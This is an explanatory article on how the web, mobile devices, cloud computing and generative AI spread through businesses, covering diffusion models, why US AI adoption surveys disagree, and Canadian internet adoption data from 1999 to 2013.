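# How fast the web, mobile devices, cloud computing and generative AI spread through businesses

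## What it means for a technology to spread through businesses

The diffusion of a technology is its spread through a population of people or firms over time. Economists and sociologists have studied diffusion since the middle of the twentieth century, beginning with farm seed and industrial machinery, because an invention that few people use has little social or economic effect. Since the mid-1990s, the World Wide Web, mobile devices, cloud computing and generative AI have spread through businesses, each building on the ones before. All four gave firms new ways to work and outsiders new ways to reach a firm's data. AI agents, a newer form of generative AI that can take actions as well as answer questions, have also begun to spread.

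### What each technology changed inside a firm

The web let firms publish sites that customers, suppliers and strangers could all reach. Many firms began by posting a brochure and later took orders and payments, which meant connecting stock and customer records to a public network. Mobile devices, especially the smartphones and tablets that spread from the late 2000s, let employees use work email and files outside the office, often on their own phones. Cloud computing let firms rent computing power, storage and software over the internet instead of buying servers. A department could set up a system with a credit card, without asking the IT staff, and the firm's data moved onto the provider's machines.

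Generative AI produces text, images or program code in response to a request in ordinary language. It reached a mass market in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. It changed how individual employees draft, summarize and program, and they often started using it in a browser before any manager had decided to buy it.

An AI agent is a system built on a language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, that takes actions with tools and accounts. A chatbot can draft an email that moves a meeting, while an agent with access to the mailbox and calendar can also find a free hour, send the email and change the calendar entry. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), written for the French data protection authority, describes how such a system receives a request, plans steps, carries them out with its tools, and observes each result before going on. ChatGPT gained these abilities gradually.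 The first version only generated text. Web browsing came in March 2023, and in June 2025 OpenAI added support for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that lets a language model operate other companies' applications. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* that agents work autonomously for hours, debug code, manage email and shop for goods.

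Official bodies do not agree on the definition of an AI agent. Darous counts around ten definitions in a single report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and defines an agent as software that can change something outside the conversation, which excludes software that only looks up information. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses "agentic AI" only for several coordinated agents that pursue a goal over a long period. These differences affect any count of adopters. OpenAI's first custom agents, in November 2023, were little more than chatbots with standing instructions, so a firm that uses one of those and a firm whose software places orders unattended could both truthfully report that they use agents.

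### Why adoption tends to follow an S

The share of people or firms using a technology usually follows an S-shaped curve over time, starting nearly flat, steepening and then flattening again. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted this curve to American farmers' switch to hybrid seed and described the differences between regions with three numbers, for when the switch began, how fast it went and where it levelled off. Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, applied the idea to industry with a model of how firms imitate one another, which he tested on twelve innovations. The sociologist Everett Rogers emphasized communication. In his account, summarized in *Dissemination and Implementation Science for Public Health Professionals*, an innovation spreads through a social system from a few innovators to a majority and finally to people he called laggards. In marketing,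 Frank Bass's *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) related the timing of a buyer's first purchase to the number of people who had already bought.

Geroski's survey, *Models of Technology Diffusion*, compares two mechanisms that can produce the S-shaped curve. In the epidemic model, firms hold off because they lack information, which they get from existing users. Growth is slow at first because there are few users to learn from. It is fastest when about half of the eventual adopters have joined, because users and non-users then meet most often, and it slows again when most users meet only other users. The probit model doesn't depend on word of mouth. As *Innovation and Diffusion* (Hall, 2004) explains, firms expect different benefits from the same technology, with most near the average and few at either extreme. As the price falls, the technology becomes worth buying first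 for the few firms with most to gain, then for the large middle group, and finally for the few with least to gain.

The shape of an adoption curve therefore does not show what caused it, and forecasts depend on the cause. If firms have not adopted a technology because they do not know about it, publicity will speed adoption, but if they would benefit from it less than other firms do, only a better or cheaper product will. Generative AI was famous within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so lack of awareness can hardly explain why some firms still held back a year later.

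Supply can also delay adoption. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) found that farmers in parts of Iowa and northern Illinois had planted a tenth of their corn with hybrid seed by 1936, while farmers in parts of Alabama and Georgia passed that mark only after 1948. The southern farmers were later partly because breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality and seed companies went first to the largest markets. Good southern hybrids appeared only in the mid-1940s. Measuring how long a technology took to spread requires choosing a start date, and counting from the invention can make users look slow when they had nothing suitable to buy.

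Metcalfe's *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation* reports Mansfield's finding that five to ten years passed on average before half of the firms in an industry began to use an important innovation. Profitability and capital cost accounted for about nine tenths of the differences in speed. The innovations he studied included coke ovens, mining machines, continuous strip mills and other heavy equipment. A chatbot subscription requires almost no capital, so by Mansfield's reasoning firms should adopt one faster than they adopted that equipment. Rogers's list of attributes that help an innovation spread, which Hall reproduces, also suggests fast adoption, because a chatbot is easy to try, simple to operate and compatible with work that people already do at a keyboard.

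### The logistic curve

The usual formula for the S-shape is the logistic curve:

p(t) = K / (1 + e^(-b(t - m)))

Here p(t) is the adoption rate, meaning the share of a stated population that uses the technology at time t, and e is the constant 2.718... The ceiling K is the share that eventually adopts. The midpoint m is the date at which adoption reaches half of the ceiling. The slope b is the growth rate per year, which sets how steeply the curve climbs.

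In the epidemic story, adoption grows at a yearly rate of b × p × (1 - p/K), which is the slope times the current users times the fraction of the ceiling not yet reached. The logistic curve is the solution of that equation. Early on, when adoption is far below the ceiling, it multiplies by about 2.7 a year if the slope is 1 and by about 1.6 if the slope is 0.5.

Two technologies can both end up in 80% of firms and reach their midpoint in year 5, and differ only in the slope of their adoption curves.

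| Year | Adoption, slope 1.0 | Adoption, slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 21.5% |
| 5 | 40% | 40% |
| 7 | 70.5% | 58.5% |
| 9 | 78.6% | 70.5% |

A technology with a slope of 1.0 takes four years to climb from 12% to 88% of its ceiling, and one with a slope of 0.5 takes eight. Griliches gave the same conversion for corn. In year 3 the slower technology is well ahead because its climb began earlier. Comparing adoption levels on a single date can therefore make the slower technology look faster, so economists compare slopes.

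An estimated slope depends on the assumed ceiling, K. For any two surveys, the slope b is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of p / (K - p), where p is the share of firms using the technology. If 10% of firms use a technology one year and 20% the next, the slope is 0.81 with a ceiling of 100% and 1.39 with a ceiling of 30%. Early in a technology's spread, nobody knows which ceiling is right. By 1959, hybrid corn had reached nearly 100% of corn acreage in most of the Corn Belt, but it had levelled off at 30 to 60% in the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, where the seed was profitable only on the better land.

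The ceiling can also move. Hall stresses that suppliers improve a technology while it spreads, partly in response to its users, which makes it worth having for firms that had no use for the first version. Metcalfe points out that if the ceiling rises this way, the observed curve may look like one logistic stacked on another. Trajtenberg and Yitzhaki argue in *The Diffusion of Innovations* that assuming a logistic shape at all can badly bias comparisons of speed. They prefer Gini's mean difference, the average gap between the adoption dates of two adopters picked at random. This measure suits a finished wave such as the web better than one still under way, where many adoption dates lie in the future. For generative AI, the logistic remains the practical tool, provided the analyst tries several ceilings.

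### First use, regular use and reorganized work

"Adoption" can mean that someone at a firm has used a technology once. In a stronger sense, it means that people there use it routinely for some part of the work, and in the strongest, that the firm has rearranged jobs, procedures and other equipment around it. These stages can be years apart.

The spread of hybrid corn shows the difference between trying a technology and using it fully. Almost no Iowa farmer planted all his corn acreage with hybrid seed at first; farmers tested it on a small part and planted more as their doubts faded. Railroads were slower still. Metcalfe reports Mansfield's finding that, of 30 randomly chosen railroads that switched to diesel locomotives, more than 70% took over eight years to complete the change and 10% took more than 14. Firms that start late tend to catch up, however, because they replace their old methods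 faster than the pioneers did, as Mansfield notes in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*.

Reorganizing the business is the slowest part of adopting a technology. Electric motors supplied about 4% of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1898, and the change to electricity took some 40 years because factories needed new layouts and a new division of tasks before they could gain much from electric power. Hall cites the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's estimate that a new computer system costs about ten times as much as its hardware, with most of the remainder spent on training and changes in how people work. Such changes need the consent of people who may not have been paying attention. *The Process of Adopting Innovations in Organizations* (Van de Ven, 1991) retells the case of a British hospital whose planners chose a standard design that put all treatment in one place. The doctors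 on the design team contributed almost nothing until they noticed, very late, how the plan would affect their working conditions and their control over their activities, and by then the building needed structural alterations.

Hiring for jobs related to a new technology takes around 50 years to spread fully from the places that pioneered it, according to *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2025), which tracked phrases for new technologies in patents, job postings and companies' earnings calls. A technology can therefore be in most firms within a few years and still be decades from its full effect on employment.

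The gap between trying a technology and using it regularly may be especially wide for generative AI. Hall observes that firms rarely abandon a technology once they have sunk money in it, but drop management practices more easily because adopting them took mostly their own time and effort. Chatbots are similarly easy to drop, since a firm can stop using one at the end of the month. Some figures for AI agents also combine use with intention. The OECD cites survey data in which nearly half of the respondents on Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, use agents or plan to, and it warns against mistaking adoption for maturity.

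A technology can create risks before a firm reorganizes around it. A single employee can expose a confidential contract by pasting it into a chatbot, whether or not the firm has a plan for AI. First use is therefore a good indicator of when a firm starts to need controls, but a weak one of economic effect.

### Three lags and two questions

The incident lag is the time from a technology's start date to a specified kind of security incident. The start date is usually the year of the first mass-market product. The kind of incident matters because a researcher's demonstration of an attack, a criminal's first successful attack and a breach that costs millions can happen years apart.

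The rule lag runs from the same start date to a public standard or law that covers the technology. Deciding whether a law covers a technology takes care, because general laws can apply to a product from its first day. Darous notes that European data protection and AI law already apply to agents, but argues that their implementation must adapt to systems that act on a user's behalf. Announcing planned standards does not end the lag. NIST launched an initiative in February 2026 to produce agent standards, and its first step was to ask for comments.

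A firm's control lag is the time from the day it adopts a technology to the day it has a working control over it. For agents, a control might be a list of every agent in the company, a limit on the accounts each agent can use, or a log of agents' actions that somebody reads. Together, these lags produce the control gap, which is the share of all firms that use the technology without a stated control at a given time.

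A comparison of the four waves should answer two questions. The first is whether generative AI spread through businesses faster than the web, mobile devices and cloud computing did, as people often assert. A bookseller's description of the fifth edition of Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* suggested something similar about the internet of the 1990s. The second is whether and how soon AI agents will spread further than the controls that firms place on them.

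The faster a technology spreads, the larger its control gap can become, even if each firm adds controls just as promptly. Suppose every firm in the table above gets a control working one year after it adopts. The control gap then peaks at about 10% of all firms for the technology with a slope of 0.5 and at nearly 20% for the one with a slope of 1.0. The second peak is higher because twice as many firms are in their first year of use at the same time.

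## How business adoption is measured, and why the figures disagree

The United States had at least three published estimates of AI adoption at the end of 2025. The rate was about 18% in a Census Bureau survey of firms, about 41% in a survey of workers, and about 78% in a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives. Allen (2026) compared them for the Federal Reserve Board in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*.

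| Survey | Who answers | What they report | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | About 20,000 businesses every two weeks | Whether the business used AI in any function in the last two weeks | Every firm once | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | 5,000 to 6,000 people every quarter | Whether they use generative AI for their job | Every worker once | 41% |
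| Survey of Business Uncertainty | 1,032 executives | Whether their firm uses any of seven kinds of AI | Each firm in proportion to its workers | 78% |

Estimates have disagreed this widely before. Allen cites a review of 16 surveys in which estimates of AI use at work ranged from about 5% to 40% in mid-2024. People also drop qualifiers when they repeat the figures. Davis, Foster and colleagues (2026), some of whom helped to run the executives' survey, later wrote that 78% of US firms use AI, when in fact the firms that use it employ about 78% of workers.

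### The Census Bureau's survey

The U.S. Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) since September 2023. According to the bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), it draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses each year and divides it into six panels. It sends the questionnaire to one panel of about 200,000 every two weeks, so each business receives it once every 12 weeks. The sample covers firms of every size that have employees, but leaves out farms, railroads, religious organizations and government.

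Respondents to the BTOS report on the previous two weeks. A firm that tried a chatbot in the spring and then dropped it therefore counts as a non-user. So does a firm that uses AI only for its annual report, unless the form arrives soon after it has done so. The short window makes the BTOS closer to a measure of regular use than of first use.

The survey is voluntary, and few businesses answer it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of around 10% when the bureau put extra questions about AI to the whole sample between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 businesses still answered, so chance errors are small. The bigger risk is that the businesses that answer differ from those that don't. The bureau adjusts for differences by state, industry and size, which corrects the result if, say, restaurants respond less often than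 law firms, but not if AI users are more willing than similar non-users to fill in an online form. The size adjustment is also coarse, since it puts a firm with 25 employees in the same class as one with 25,000.

About a tenth of respondents say they do not know whether their business used AI. The bureau includes them in the total when it calculates the adoption rate, which has the same effect as counting them as non-users. Excluding them would raise the rate from 18% to about 20%.

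### A few words that moved the rate by eight points

Until the autumn of 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". It chose this narrow wording to capture significant use, which its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) contrasts with simple tasks like drafting emails.

Many respondents understood the question differently. *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, by the lead economist of Ramp, a corporate card and bill payment company, quotes the bureau's account of its interviews with businesses. Some thought the question did not apply to them because they did not see themselves as producers of goods or services. Others answered no, then mentioned using AI for hiring, accounting or project management.

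In the survey round that began on November 17, 2025, the bureau asked instead about AI "in any of its business functions". Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment* that the measured rate went from about 10% to about 18%. Allen found that it had risen by 3.9 percentage points over the year before the change. The new wording therefore raised the figure about twice as much as a year of actual spread had.

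No single multiplier can join the old figures to the new ones, because the jump varied by industry. Allen calculates that it was 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing, where much of the use was presumably in offices rather than on the factory floor. The bureau also lost three rounds of data to a federal shutdown just before the change. According to Ramp's article, a Census economist who worked on the survey opposed the new wording because it meant starting again and losing track of growth since 2023. It is safest to treat the results as two separate series and measure growth only within each.

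The wording changed again in the round that began on October 19, 2026. Executive Order 14434 had told federal agencies in September 2026 to call AI "Super Intelligence". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the new question, which asks about the use of "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. Its examples include generative SI for marketing or coding and SI-powered forecasting, whereas the 2025 list had technical terms such as machine learning and natural language processing.

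The second change seems to have had little effect so far. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the healthcare data consultancy Kent Applied, lists the results for every round. The last figure under the old name was 24.6%, and the first two under the new one were 24.2% and 25.0%. The rate had been rising by about half a point per round since July. If that had continued, the two new figures would have been 25.1% and 25.6%, less than one point higher than they were. The series has moved by more than that with no change of wording, as when it fell from 18.9% to 17.5% between two rounds early in 2026. Each round goes to a different panel, and not all six panels will have answered the new question until early January 2027. A confusing name and clearer examples could also be raising and lowering the rate at the same time.

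### Counting firms and counting workers

The example below shows how much the method of counting can matter. It is an invented economy of 100 firms and 3,000 workers.

| Workers per firm | Firms | Workers | Firms that use AI | Workers in firms that use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 900 | 15 | 150 |
| 100 | 9 | 900 | 4 | 400 |
| 1,200 | 1 | 1,200 | 1 | 1,200 |
| All | 100 | 3,000 | 20 | 1,750 |

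The firm-weighted adoption rate, which counts every firm once, is 20%. The employment-weighted rate, which weights each firm by its number of workers, is 58%, because the firms that use AI employ 1,750 of the 3,000 workers. If the largest firm stopped using AI, the firm-weighted rate would fall by one point, to 19%, and the employment-weighted rate by 40 points, to 18%.

The share of workers who use AI differs from both rates. If 40% of workers at the adopting firms use it, that is 700 workers, or 23% of the total. If one in ten workers at the other firms also uses a chatbot without telling anyone, the share rises to 27.5%. A single economy can therefore have correct adoption rates of 20%, 27.5% and 58%, depending on what is measured.

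American firms are also very unequal in size. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of the total and employ 26.6% of workers, while those with 250 or more make up 0.9% and employ 56.2%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when weighted by employment. The gap between these rates is smaller than in the invented economy because most large American firms still did not report using AI. By Willison's calculation, about 30% of firms with 250 or more employees reported using it in the surveys up to early 2026, and about 41% in those up to early October.

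Allen thought the most important reason for the gap between 18% and 78% was differences in the samples and in what each survey counts. A month after his note, the Census Bureau published an employment-weighted rate. Weighting raises the Census figure by 14 points, about a quarter of the 60-point gap. In the executives' survey, counting each respondent equally lowers the rate only from 78% to 69.4%, although that sample has a much larger share of large firms than the economy does. Most of the gap must therefore come from the questions and from who answered them. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* also attributes most of the disagreement between firm surveys to measurement.

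The firm-weighted rate shows how many organizations need controls, so it is the one to use for the control gap. The employment-weighted rate gives a rough upper limit on how many people have access to the technology through their employer.

### What respondents know and what they are asked

The Atlanta Fed's question covers seven categories, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning, so a warehouse with robots could count as an adopter even if nobody there had used a language model. When Allen counts only language models, the employment-weighted adoption rate falls from 78% to 54%. A list may also remind executives of uses they would not think of when asked a general question.

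Executives should know what their firm has bought. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, who ran similar surveys in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, argue in *Firm Data on AI* (2026) that executives are best placed to judge how AI will affect their own firms. But executives may also want to appear up to date. Allen suggests that people may have hidden their use of AI soon after ChatGPT appeared, when companies were worried about security, and that leaders may now feel obliged to report some.

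People who answer surveys for their firms can also miss what employees do. When the Census Bureau asked businesses whether their workers used AI for work tasks, 23% said yes, and these firms employed 41% of workers. In the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks workers themselves, about 41% of all workers used generative AI for their jobs. If both figures were right and the surveys covered the same people, every worker in the firms that said yes would have to use AI, and no worker anywhere else could. Some of the mismatch arises because the worker survey includes government employees and its main question is not limited to the past two weeks, as the Census question is. But even when the worker survey counts only people who used generative AI for work in the previous week, the rate is 35%. Most likely, many of the people who answered for their firms did not know about their colleagues' use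 or did not count it.

Such gaps in knowledge matter for security because a firm cannot control use that it does not know about. Early surveys found a good deal of unsanctioned use, meaning that employees used technology their organization had not approved. Allen doubts that this still explains much of the difference between surveys, since executives now report high adoption too. His argument is convincing for the executives' survey, but less so for the Census figures, which are much lower.

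Asking workers directly avoids this problem, but the answer still depends on how often someone must use a tool to count as a user. In November 2025, 40.7% of workers used generative AI for their job at all, 35.2% had used it in the previous week, and 12% had used it every day that week. The size of these surveys also limits their precision. The Real-Time Population Survey has some 5,000 respondents, so chance alone should seldom move its rate by more than two or three points. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) notes that the rate fell from 45.2% to 40.5% between the second and third quarters of 2026, with no explanation so far. Either use really fell or something about the sample changed. Other worker surveys give mixed results. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which tracks several, reported in November 2026 that one showed a decrease in use at work while two showed continued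 increases.

### Payments, managers and chat logs

Payment records don't depend on respondents' memory or the wording of survey questions. Ramp counts a business as an adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product through Ramp's cards or bill-payment service. By this measure, 55.9% of the more than 85,000 American businesses in Ramp's data were adopters in September 2026, more than twice the Census rate for the end of that month.

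Ramp's figure is biased downward because it misses free tools and employees' personal accounts. It is also biased upward by its sample. Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026) acknowledges that its customers are more "tech-forward" than typical American businesses. Firm size explains little of the gap with the Census Bureau. Half of Ramp's small businesses (those with fewer than 25 employees) paid for AI in September 2026, while no size class below 50 employees in the Census data had a rate above 24%. Because the two sources differ so much at similar firm sizes, a large part of the gap probably comes from the kind of firm that becomes a Ramp customer.

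Payments can also show how intensively firms use AI. Among Ramp's paying customers in September 2026, the median firm spent $15.70 per employee per month on AI, while the median among the top 1% spent $9,567.53. The headline figure counts both as adopters. But a payment does not prove that anyone used the product, and payment datasets also define adopters differently. JPMorganChase uses "adopters" for small businesses that have ever paid for an AI service and "users" for those paying in a given period. Its number of adopters can never fall, because a firm that cancelled after a month still counts.

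The highest rates tend to come from surveys of managers. In the consulting firm McKinsey's yearly survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), nearly nine in ten respondents worked for organizations that regularly used AI in at least one business function. The 1,719 respondents came from 97 countries, and 36% worked for organizations with annual revenue above $1 billion. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world economic output, but this does not reduce the influence of large companies. Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that the result is not a count of all firms and does not prove that AI is in use throughout the respondents' organizations. Only 44% of respondents reported that AI was scaling across their enterprise.

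McKinsey's figures are also hard to compare over time because its definition of an AI user has changed. In 2017 an organization had to use AI at scale or in a core part of its business to count as a user. From 2020 it had to have adopted AI in at least one function, and from 2025 it had to use AI regularly in at least one function.

AI companies' usage logs record what people type on an enormous scale, but they contain no information about people who do not use the product, so they are unsuitable for calculating an adoption rate. They are also a less reliable guide to how workers use AI than they seem. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared logs with its own national survey of workers and found that the logs put too many chats into generic activities that many occupations share. The likely reason, according to Brown, is that a chat log does not show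 the user's job. A request to improve a paragraph looks much the same whether it comes from a nurse or a lawyer.

### Comparing like with like

A fair comparison between technologies needs the same unit, size cutoff and kind of question. In the invented economy, comparing a firm-weighted rate for the web with an employment-weighted rate for AI would make AI look almost three times as widespread as the web, even if both had spread equally far.

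Many surveys of business technology leave out small firms, which can change the adoption rate they report. If the survey of the invented economy covered only firms with at least 100 workers, it would find that five of the ten firms used AI, or 50%, while a survey of all 100 firms would find 20%. The effect of a cutoff depends on how use varies with firm size. In the Census data for the autumn of 2026, 23.3% of firms with one to four employees used AI, slightly more than the 22.1% among firms with 10 to 19. Leaving out American firms with fewer than ten employees would therefore change the current AI rate only slightly, but a survey of firms with at least 250 would give 40.7%.

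Survey questions differ in the period, purpose and technology they ask about. More firms will have ever used a technology than used it in the last two weeks, as the payment data show. The change in wording from "producing goods or services" to "any of its business functions" shows how much purpose matters. The BTOS asks about AI in general, which includes machine-learning systems that firms ran long before ChatGPT, so it does not measure the spread of generative AI alone. The worker survey asks specifically about generative AI, and could fairly be compared with a survey that asked workers in the 1990s whether they used the internet for their jobs.

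## How the web spread through businesses

The internet became a commercial network in 1995, when the US government retired NSFNET, a publicly funded backbone that had restricted business traffic, and private carriers took over the long-distance links. About half of Canadian firms were online by 1999, and three quarters by 2002. Most of these firms used the internet for email and browsing. Far fewer changed how they sold or operated, and many of those that tried selling online soon stopped.

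Canada has yearly data on these changes from 1999, but the United States had no such record. In *Digital Dispersion*, Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2002) found it remarkable that no US agency planned to collect comprehensive statistics on business internet use, and that the Census Bureau did not plan to follow up its one large survey of manufacturing plants. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, began its regular survey only in the early 2000s, and that survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees.

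### The Canadian record

The earliest figures come from the Canadian Federation of Independent Business, an association of small and medium-sized firms. *Canadian Small Business Internet Use On the Rise* (Cox, 1998) reported that 43% of the owners the federation surveyed had internet access in early 1998, more than four times the share when it first asked two and a half years earlier. This implies that fewer than 11% had access in late 1995. By the end of 1999, the share had reached 65%.

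Statistics Canada first surveyed the whole private sector for 1999 and found 53% of firms online, 12 points below the federation's result. Industry Canada's *Review of Statistics Canada Survey* (2000) called the two results similar, but the gap was about as large as a year's growth. Firm size explains much of it. In the federation's survey, 55% of firms with fewer than five employees were online, against 91% of those with 100 to 499. According to Small Business Quarterly's *Internet Use Among SMEs* (2000), 78% of Canadian businesses had fewer than five employees. Weighting the federation's results to match would lower its total to about 58%. The rest of the gap may reflect differences between owners who join a business association and those who don't.

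The official survey is the better guide to the level of adoption. Bakker (2000) reports in *Information and Communications Technologies and Electronic Commerce in Canadian Industry* that the survey went to about 23,000 firms and that 65% answered. By comparison, only about 10% answered the US Census Bureau's recent extra questions on AI. Statistics Canada telephoned a random sample of the firms that had not answered and found they were as likely to use the internet as those that had.

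The table shows the share of private firms in each year, counting every firm once. The figures come from Statistics Canada. Those for 1999 and 2000 are from *Electronic commerce and technology, 2000* (2001), those for 2001 to 2007 are from a later summary, and the last two rows are from *Digital Technology and Internet Use, 2012* (2013) and *Digital technology and Internet use, 2013* (2014).

| Year | Use the internet | Have a website | Buy online | Sell online |
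|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 52.8% | 21.7% | 13.8% | 10.1% |
| 2000 | 63.4% | 25.7% | 18.2% | 6.4% |
| 2001 | 70.8% | 28.6% | 22.4% | 6.7% |
| 2002 | 75.7% | 31.5% | 31.7% | 7.5% |
| 2003 | 78.2% | 34.0% | 37.2% | 7.1% |
| 2004 | 81.6% | 36.8% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| 2005 | 81.6% | 38.3% | 43.4% | 7.3% |
| 2006 | 82.8% | 39.7% | 44.8% | 8.0% |
| 2007 | 86.7% | 41.4% | 48.5% | 8.2% |
| 2012 | 87% | 45% | almost 50% | 11% |
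| 2013 | 89% | 46% | 47% | 13% |

The series has two breaks. The first two surveys left out construction firms, which were somewhat less likely than average to be online, so adding them later made growth look slightly slower than it was. The agency then redesigned the survey for 2012, after a gap of five years.

The firms that stayed offline were mostly very small. In 2002, 93% of firms with 20 or more employees used the internet, compared with 76% of all firms, according to Statistics Canada's *Electronic commerce and technology* (2003). The firms that used it accounted for 97% of economic activity. Individual employees got access later. In 1999, 28% of private-sector employees had internet access at work, and 52% did in 2002. The share who used the internet for their jobs was probably lower, since these figures count everyone with access.

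As the internet spread, growth slowed more than a single logistic curve would predict. With a ceiling of 90%, the federation's figures give a slope of at least 0.76 a year from late 1995 to early 1998, and about 0.65 from the end of 1997 to the end of 1999. The official figures give 0.44 from 1999 to 2002. Raising the ceiling to 100% lowers all three slopes but leaves them in the same order. Growth probably slowed this much because the curve combines large firms, which connected quickly, with many small firms that connected more slowly. A fair comparison with another technology therefore needs slopes from the same part of each curve, because the web spread much faster in its first three years than in its fifth to eighth.

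### Computers first, then connections

Most firms already owned most of the equipment they needed for basic internet use. Personal computers had been spreading through offices since the early 1980s, and 82% of Canadian firms had a computer or terminal in 1999. A firm with either one and a telephone line needed only a modem and a subscription to get online. Counting from 1995 therefore leaves out more than a decade of spending on computers that made the web's rapid spread possible.

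The number of firms with computers also limited how far the internet could spread. In 1999 about two thirds of the Canadian firms with computers were online. By 2004 more than nine tenths were, so further growth depended increasingly on firms that had never bought a computer. In 2012, 76% of the firms still offline told Statistics Canada that they did not need the internet for their business.

Internal networks mattered less for a first connection to the internet. Among the large American workplaces that Forman and colleagues studied, 81% had internet access but only 57% had a local network linking their computers, so many must have gone online before they had one. Only 39% had a server or other large machine, which a firm would want to run its own online ordering.

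High-speed connections spread later than internet access itself. Uhrbach and van Tol, in *Information and communication technology use*, report that 35% of Canadian firms had high-speed internet in 2000 and 58% in 2002. The share was 72% by 2004, according to Insurance-Canada.ca's *Electronic commerce and technology* (2005), which reprints an official release. A dial-up line was good enough for email, but slow for browsing suppliers' catalogues and impractical for hosting a website. The share of firms buying online rose from 18% in 2000 to 42% in 2004. Faster lines probably helped, although firms were also gaining experience and suppliers were selling more goods online.

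Firms adopted the internet faster than they had planned. In the 1999 survey, 6.5% of firms intended to start using it within a year, but adoption rose by 10.6 points in 2000. Another 3.5% intended to start later, and 37% had no plans to use it. By 2002 only 24% of firms were offline, so at least a third of the firms with no plans must have changed their minds, unless new firms had replaced them.

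### Using the internet and changing the business

Forman and colleagues separated two levels of internet use. "Participation" meant having basic internet access for purposes such as email and browsing. "Enhancement" meant using internet technology to change internal operations or offer new services. A workplace counted as enhancing only if it had committed to at least two projects from a list that included online purchasing, customer service, technical support, and internet-based software for managing the whole company's resources.

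The data came from Harte Hanks, a market research company that interviewed businesses about their technology and sold the results to technology firms' marketing departments. The sample covered 86,879 commercial establishments with at least 100 employees, about half of those in the United States. An establishment is a single site, so a chain with 50 large stores counts 50 times.

The interviews took place between June 1998 and December 2000, and only about 40% of the data came from the last six months. The economists estimated how the date and type of interview affected the answers, and used this to predict what each site would have reported in late 2000. They then weighted the sites to match the Census Bureau's counts by industry and location.

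By the end of 2000, an estimated 88.6% of these establishments participated and 12.6% had reached enhancement. Counting sites that were only experimenting with more advanced uses would raise the enhancement rate to 23.2%. The unadjusted rates were 80.7% for participation and 11.2% for enhancement. Some upward adjustment makes sense because many sites interviewed in 1998 or 1999 would have connected by late 2000, but the exact participation rate depends on the statistical model. The gap between participation and enhancement is far too wide for the model to have caused it.

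Participation was at least 90% in all but four broad industries. Enhancement ranged from 28% among corporate headquarters and holding companies to under 6% in restaurants and bars. Most of the industries that led in enhancement had been heavy users of computers in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

The economists attribute this to the different costs of the two levels. A firm could buy email and a browser ready to use, and nearly every business got some benefit from them. An online ordering system had to work with the firm's own stock records, prices and procedures, and its builders had to deal with security and privacy. Economists call the costs of adapting a general technology to a particular business "co-invention" costs. The benefits of these systems also varied more, so a firm would invest only if it expected an advantage over its competitors.

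Location provides some support for this explanation. A follow-up paper, *City or Country* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2004), compared establishments of similar size in the same industry. Those in cities were slightly less likely than rural ones to participate, but about one percentage point more likely to have reached enhancement, a meaningful difference when the average was only 12.6%. Cities have more of the specialists whom firms hire to adapt complex systems, but firms don't need specialists for basic uses such as email.

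Canadian firms, however, gave more weight to a lack of benefit than to cost. Among those that neither bought nor sold online in 2000, 56% said their goods or services did not suit internet transactions, and 36% preferred to keep their current business model. Only 12% said development and maintenance cost too much, and 10% said they lacked skilled staff. The preference for the current model may partly reflect the cost of reorganizing. Websites were cheap: about 85% of the firms that had one in 1999 spent less than $5,000 that year on maintaining and upgrading it. Yet most firms had no website in 2013, when nearly nine in ten used the internet. The ceiling on adoption was evidently much lower for websites than for internet use, as the probit model would predict for a technology that only some firms find useful.

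Forman and colleagues knew of no earlier major technology, including electricity, the telephone and the automobile, that had spread as fast to as many different industries as the internet. People now make the same claim about generative AI. Forman and colleagues based theirs on the 88.6% rate, which covers only basic use at large workplaces, and they warned against comparing the internet with earlier technologies without allowing for the cost of adapting each one. Measured by enhancement, the web had reached one in eight large workplaces after more than five years.

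### Firms that stopped selling online

The share of Canadian firms selling online fell from 10.1% in 1999 to 6.4% in 2000. Among firms that answered the survey in both years, five stopped selling online for every two that started. If that ratio held for all firms, about six in ten of the 1999 sellers had stopped within a year.

This turnover continued as the total began to recover. In 2001, according to IT World Canada's *StatsCan*, four firms stopped selling online for every five that started. In 2002, 43% of the previous year's online sellers stopped, and seven firms stopped for every ten that started. More than half of the firms selling online in 2002 must therefore have been new to it, although the share of firms selling online had risen by less than a percentage point.

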